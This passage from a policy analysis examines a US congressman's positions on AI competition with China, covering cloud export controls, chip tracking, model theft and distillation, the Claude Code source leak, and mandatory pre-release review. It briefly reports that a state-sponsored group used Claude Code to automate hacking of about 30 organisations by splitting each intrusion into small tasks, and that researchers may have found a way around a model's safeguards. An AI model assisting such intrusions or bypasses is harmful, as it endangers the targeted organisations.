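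His own proposal, the Cloud Security Act, is more modest. He introduced it with Moolenaar on June 26, 2026, saying that adversaries must not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill deals with section 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. This privacy law generally bars companies that store or process data for the public from revealing what their customers keep there, and from giving customer records to the government. It has exceptions, such as for emergencies that threaten someone's life, but none written for a customer who seems to be training a model for the Chinese military. Investigators can get a warrant or court order only once they have a reason to suspect the customer, and often only the cloud provider is in a position to give them that reason.

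The bill would let providers "voluntarily report suspected misuse" to the Commerce Department when the customers are linked to US adversaries, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). In the same release, Moolenaar described something stricter, saying the bill "will require" cloud platforms to protect their products by "verifying the identity of their users".

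Those are different policies. An identity check would apply to every customer and make the provider responsible for knowing who they were, much as banks are, whereas a provider could choose not to make a voluntary report. The summary from Moolenaar's own committee, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), supports Gottheimer's account. It describes tools for providers to flag and report suspicious behaviour, and mentions no duty to verify anyone. Moolenaar's quotation therefore probably overstates the bill, while Gottheimer's promise to give companies "the legal clarity they need" fits it.

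Voluntary reporting has weaknesses. A provider earns money from the customer it would be reporting, and a Chinese developer can avoid suspicion by renting through a shell company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Gottheimer's office named as examples of providers, have reasons to cooperate with Washington, but a Singaporean firm renting out chips in Malaysia has fewer. The bill would also reduce customers' privacy by allowing a company to pass on their data without a warrant, based on its own suspicion. The extent of that reduction depends on how narrowly the bill defines misuse and a link to an adversary.

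The bill also had a more basic problem when Gottheimer introduced it, because export controls did not account for cloud computing, as his release acknowledged. A provider could therefore have reported a Chinese customer who was breaking no export rule. The Commerce Department changed that on November 16, 2026, with a rule to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted customers from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule does more than Gottheimer's bill to stop these customers from renting chips, but it also makes the bill more useful, since the department now needs tips about who is breaking the rule.

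### The case against tight controls

Nvidia's main argument is that the United States gains when the world builds its AI on American technology. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, put this first among the principles he gave the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. On this view, a Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips and software depends on an American supplier and helps pay for the next generation of American chips, but will turn to Huawei if cut off. In *Jensen Huang*, eWeek reported that Huang has said Nvidia has "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei.

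Washington is not solely to blame for the lost sales. The week the administration published its H200 rule, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip could not enter China, according to a Reuters report cited by The Star. Huang said in March that both governments had approved sales, though Sen. Coons's office (2026) cited official testimony that seemed to contradict him. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

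China adopted a national plan to lead the semiconductor industry in 2014, well before the major American restrictions, and it tends to shut out foreign suppliers as domestic ones improve, according to the Congressional Research Service. This also weakens the claim that controls drove China to make its own chips. Controls probably do speed up that effort, because customers who would have preferred Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. That help has to be weighed against the years in which Chinese developers have to make do with weaker or fewer chips.

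Prices are some of the best evidence that the controls have an effect. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price, and attributed the increase to the crackdown on smuggling. Buyers would not pay that much if Huawei's chips were as good or if renting met all their needs. At that price, a developer with a fixed budget gets about half as many servers. The controls therefore raise a Chinese developer's costs and slow it down, but they don't stop it. DeepSeek's success with the H800 shows how much a skilled team can do with the chips it can still get.

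In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a separate objection to tracking, calling the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

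Nvidia's actions support Foster and make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking processors, which US officials can use in audits. A better objection is that tracking could deter buyers. Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote-control risks in its H20 chip, and customers elsewhere may not want an American company monitoring their hardware either. A location signal reveals much less than remote control would, but the industry has to persuade foreign buyers of that.

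### The defence bill

Congress may soon settle part of this argument, as leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three export control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

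The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored in the Senate by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, contains restrictions that Gottheimer's two bills do not. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict the machines that make advanced chips. The Cloud Security Act is not in the package and will lapse in January unless it passes some other way.

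Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that no legislation was necessary: "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced." He has a point about smuggling, which is already illegal. But the Chip Security Act is mainly a way to enforce the existing rules, since officials cannot stop a diversion they don't know about. His argument does not work for licensed sales, because the administration itself changed the rules for those, and stricter enforcement would not restore the old ones.

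Congress could still drop the measures from the bill. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to remove a similar measure. If they stay in, Gottheimer's vote on the bill in the House will be the closest thing to a recorded position from him on selling advanced chips to China, although members vote for the defence bill for many other reasons.

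## Protecting American AI models and setting rules for their makers

In June 2025, Gottheimer backed a bill about the danger of rivals stealing AI models. Chip controls do little to protect a model from theft, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied, while chips are physical goods that officials can count and locate. Anyone who copies a model's parameters gets the product of months of computing and needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

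The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) would require the National Security Agency to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft by foreign governments and other well-resourced groups. Gottheimer said he was proud to "co-lead" the bill with Darin LaHood, who chairs Gottheimer's intelligence subcommittee (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). LaHood was the formal sponsor, and Gottheimer, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were original cosponsors. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate version.

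The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the NSA to identify weak points in data centres and at AI developers, determine which components or insights would help a thief most, and propose ways to detect and respond to attacks. The NSA would also consider whether some levels of security need heavy government involvement, including by describing a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a highly secure government facility, with vetted staff and tight control over the model's parameters. The bill asks only for a study of this idea and gives the government no new power to regulate. The NSA would have 270 days to deliver a final report, including a public version.

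The playbook would cover only AI that the NSA's director thinks would pose a "grave national security threat" in the wrong hands. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed human experts at cyberattacks, work related to biological or nuclear weapons, or self-improvement.

H.R. 3919 has not left the House Intelligence Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, and will lapse in January. But as with the DeepSeek ban, Congress put a version of the idea into the defence act of December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the provision, which requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The provision adds sabotage to the threats in the House bill, but leaves out the bill's study of a government-run AI project and its reporting deadlines. The NSA may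 keep the guidance classified, so smaller developers might never see it.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

The bill's definition of theft includes copying a model through "public interfaces", the ordinary channels by which customers use it. This appears to cover distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters, and the new model mostly picks up the skills that the questions draw out, such as writing code, so it is only a partial copy. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

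Gottheimer's release said that "the CCP's DeepSeek" had used "illegal distillation techniques" to steal from American models, but did not describe the evidence. In his own quotation in the release, he warned more generally of "espionage and theft" by adversaries such as China.

Better evidence came in February 2026 from Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many, so the company had to look for patterns across accounts. In June it made a further allegation against accounts linked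 to Alibaba.

The February figures support Gottheimer's general worry better than his focus on DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1 percent, and most of the rest to MiniMax. The figures also don't show how much the companies' models improved from what they took from Claude. Anthropic accused the companies of violating its terms of service, which is easier to prove than the crime that "illegal" and "steal" imply.

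Distillation is hard to prevent because it uses the same access that the company sells, so locking down the parameters does not help. A developer can check who its customers are and block suspicious accounts, but this may turn away honest customers, and a rival can open new accounts under other names.

### The letters to Anthropic

Gottheimer raised distillation again in an April 2, 2026, letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026), Amodei wanted limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and officials responded by labeling Anthropic a national security risk.

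Gottheimer opened by defending Anthropic. In the passages published in Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*, his reason was that the United States needed the company's product. He wrote that blocking Claude from government contracts could "significantly set us back in our AI race against China". Valerie Foushee, his fellow co-chair on the Democrats' AI commission, had focused instead on surveillance and weapons when she objected to the Pentagon's pressure on the company in *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026).

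He was writing because of a leak. On March 31 a security researcher found 513,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, in a public software package, according to AI Productivity's *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks*. *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* (Schechner, 2026) reported that by the next morning the company had used a copyright request to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. The leak was the second of its kind in just over a year.

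Gottheimer warned that if Claude "is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge" in national security. That overstates what this leak could do. The leaked code directs the model, for example by giving it instructions and connecting it to software tools, but it does not contain the model's parameters. A competitor could use the code to imitate Claude Code's features but would still need its own model. Hackers could also search the code for weaknesses, which is a real risk. But replication is a much greater danger if someone steals the parameters or distils the model. Gottheimer also urged Anthropic to do "everything it can" to stop distillation by "CCP-backed companies like DeepSeek".

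His letter also raised a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign from 2025. The hackers used Claude to attack about 30 other organisations, although Axios described them as "hacking Claude". They built an automated system around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses and harvesting passwords, according to a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the targets. Gottheimer feared that its next model, Mythos, would enable more attacks of this kind. Keeping Anthropic's code secret would not prevent them, because the hackers used the product as customers, so the company has to detect misuse by its customers.

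Finally, Gottheimer asked why Anthropic had weakened some of its safety rules, apparently referring to a commitment to halt development under certain conditions, which the company had dropped in February. This concern can conflict with his concern about the race with China, because a company that stops to make a model safer may fall behind one that doesn't. He raised both in the same letter and, at least in the published passages, did not explain how Anthropic should weigh them.

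Two days before the letter, a company spokesperson told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and that no sensitive customer data had been exposed. The statement dealt only with the leak and offered reassurance about customer data, but Gottheimer was mainly worried about what competitors could learn.

Gottheimer next asked Anthropic to be more open. Instead of releasing Mythos generally, the company had given access to about forty organisations, by Gottheimer's count, so they could fix their systems first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Gottheimer wrote to Amodei that participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that kept them from telling others about critical vulnerabilities they found. For example, he said, a large hospital or utility could not warn smaller ones using similar software. He asked Anthropic to drop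 that restriction and urged OpenAI to take the same approach in its own programme.

On May 18, Gottheimer praised Anthropic for making exceptions that let participants share information about urgent threats with trusted partners. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) credits his letter. The timing makes some influence plausible, although others may also have pressed the company. This is one of the few cases in which he asked a technology company for a specific change and soon got most of it.

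Wider sharing is risky because each additional person who knows about an unrepaired flaw could leak it to an attacker. Gottheimer accepted the need for "an appropriate vetting process". His position is consistent with the April letter, since telling a hospital about a flaw in its software does not help anyone copy the model that found it. The Glasswing letter did not mention China, and its argument would apply equally if the only attackers were criminals.

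### Winning "the right way"

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would block many state AI laws. Gottheimer responded that day in a statement from his office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026). He said the country was in "a Cold War-era-style race with China" that it must win, but that "we have to win it the right way." He called the framework a half-measure and said that "voluntary standards won't do the trick". He was open to overriding state laws, but only if Congress replaced them with a comprehensive federal standard.

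He was more specific on June 2, after Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models to the government 30 days before release. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said that developers of models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological weapons, must share the models with the government and operators of critical infrastructure before releasing them. He said the process "can't be bureaucratic" but "shouldn't be optional". He cited Anthropic's handling of Mythos as proof that good companies cooperate voluntarily, but argued that the country could not count on every company to do so.

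This went well beyond H.R. 3919, a bill from a year earlier that called only for advice from the NSA. Gottheimer has not said publicly whether developers would only have to share their models with officials, or whether officials could also block a release. Sharing alone would give officials time to warn hospitals and power companies, and the developer would still decide when to release. If officials could refuse permission, the review would amount to a licence. The objections to his position depend heavily on which he wants.

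Two days later, he and his fellow co-chairs rejected a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have overridden state AI laws without requiring a review of new models, according to Simple News Channel's *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a repost of a Politico article. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the co-chairs said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and they did not support it "as it currently stands". They did not say which provisions they opposed or offer their own text. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report critical safety incidents and create a Commerce Department post for AI security, CFO Dive reported.

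### Whether rules would slow the United States

The main argument against Gottheimer's position is that regulation would help China catch up. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump had postponed the executive order in May because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. The version he later signed explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

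How much harm a review would do depends on what it delays. A developer waiting 30 days to release a model can keep using it for its own research, and the government's tests can overlap with the company's. The developer would lose at most a month of sales. Chinese competitors would have to wait too, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query. A review that delayed development would do much more harm. If the American lead is about five months, as it was between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model, an extra month would use up a fifth of it.

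A bigger problem is how officials would use the power. On June 12, ten days after signing an order that relied on voluntary cooperation, the administration placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way around them. Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was but suspended both models for all users. The government gave no official explanation at the time. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

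Gottheimer told Politico that the episode had made clear "the importance of actually mandatory reviews", and that he would "certainly support" legislation requiring them. He did not say in those remarks whether the controls were justified. Ted Lieu, the commission's third co-chair, joined Obernolte and two other members in asking the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evidence and criteria, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Gottheimer did not sign the request.

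Both sides of the debate over mandatory review can cite this episode. Opponents can point out that officials took two leading American products offline without explaining why, and that a permanent power would let them do it again. Axios warned that foreign customers might decide not to build on American AI. That would help Chinese developers win those customers. But the administration did this without a review law. A statute with a deadline, a published standard and a right of appeal could have constrained it, as Trahan suggested when she called for rules "built to last beyond any one administration". Gottheimer's case would be stronger if he proposed those limits himself.

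### Talking to Beijing

On September 18, 2026, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 other Democrats urged the administration to begin a sustained dialogue with China on AI risks. They wanted shared safety standards and red lines, a crisis channel, contact between researchers, and efforts to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties. They argued that the two countries had no reliable way to warn each other of dangers "that neither country can manage alone".

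House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists Lieu as a signatory, but not Gottheimer. Foushee and most other House Democrats did not sign either, so his absence is weak evidence that he opposes talks. He does not appear to have commented publicly on them since, even though the US and Chinese governments have gone ahead with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) discusses.

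James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued for AI talks with China in terms that a China hawk could accept. The CCP "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do, he said in November, as quoted in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026). His argument relies on China's self-interest and requires little trust. Beijing might still break a promise about its AI research undetected, or use the talks to seek weaker chip controls. Those are good reasons to be wary of an agreement on red lines, which would need verification, but much weaker objections to an emergency channel, which commits neither side to slowing down.

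Gottheimer's Cold War comparison doesn't rule out diplomacy. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later signed arms control treaties while continuing to compete. Talks might also help fill a gap in his proposals. A mandatory review would cover models from American companies, but only Beijing could have required Zhipu to hold its model back.
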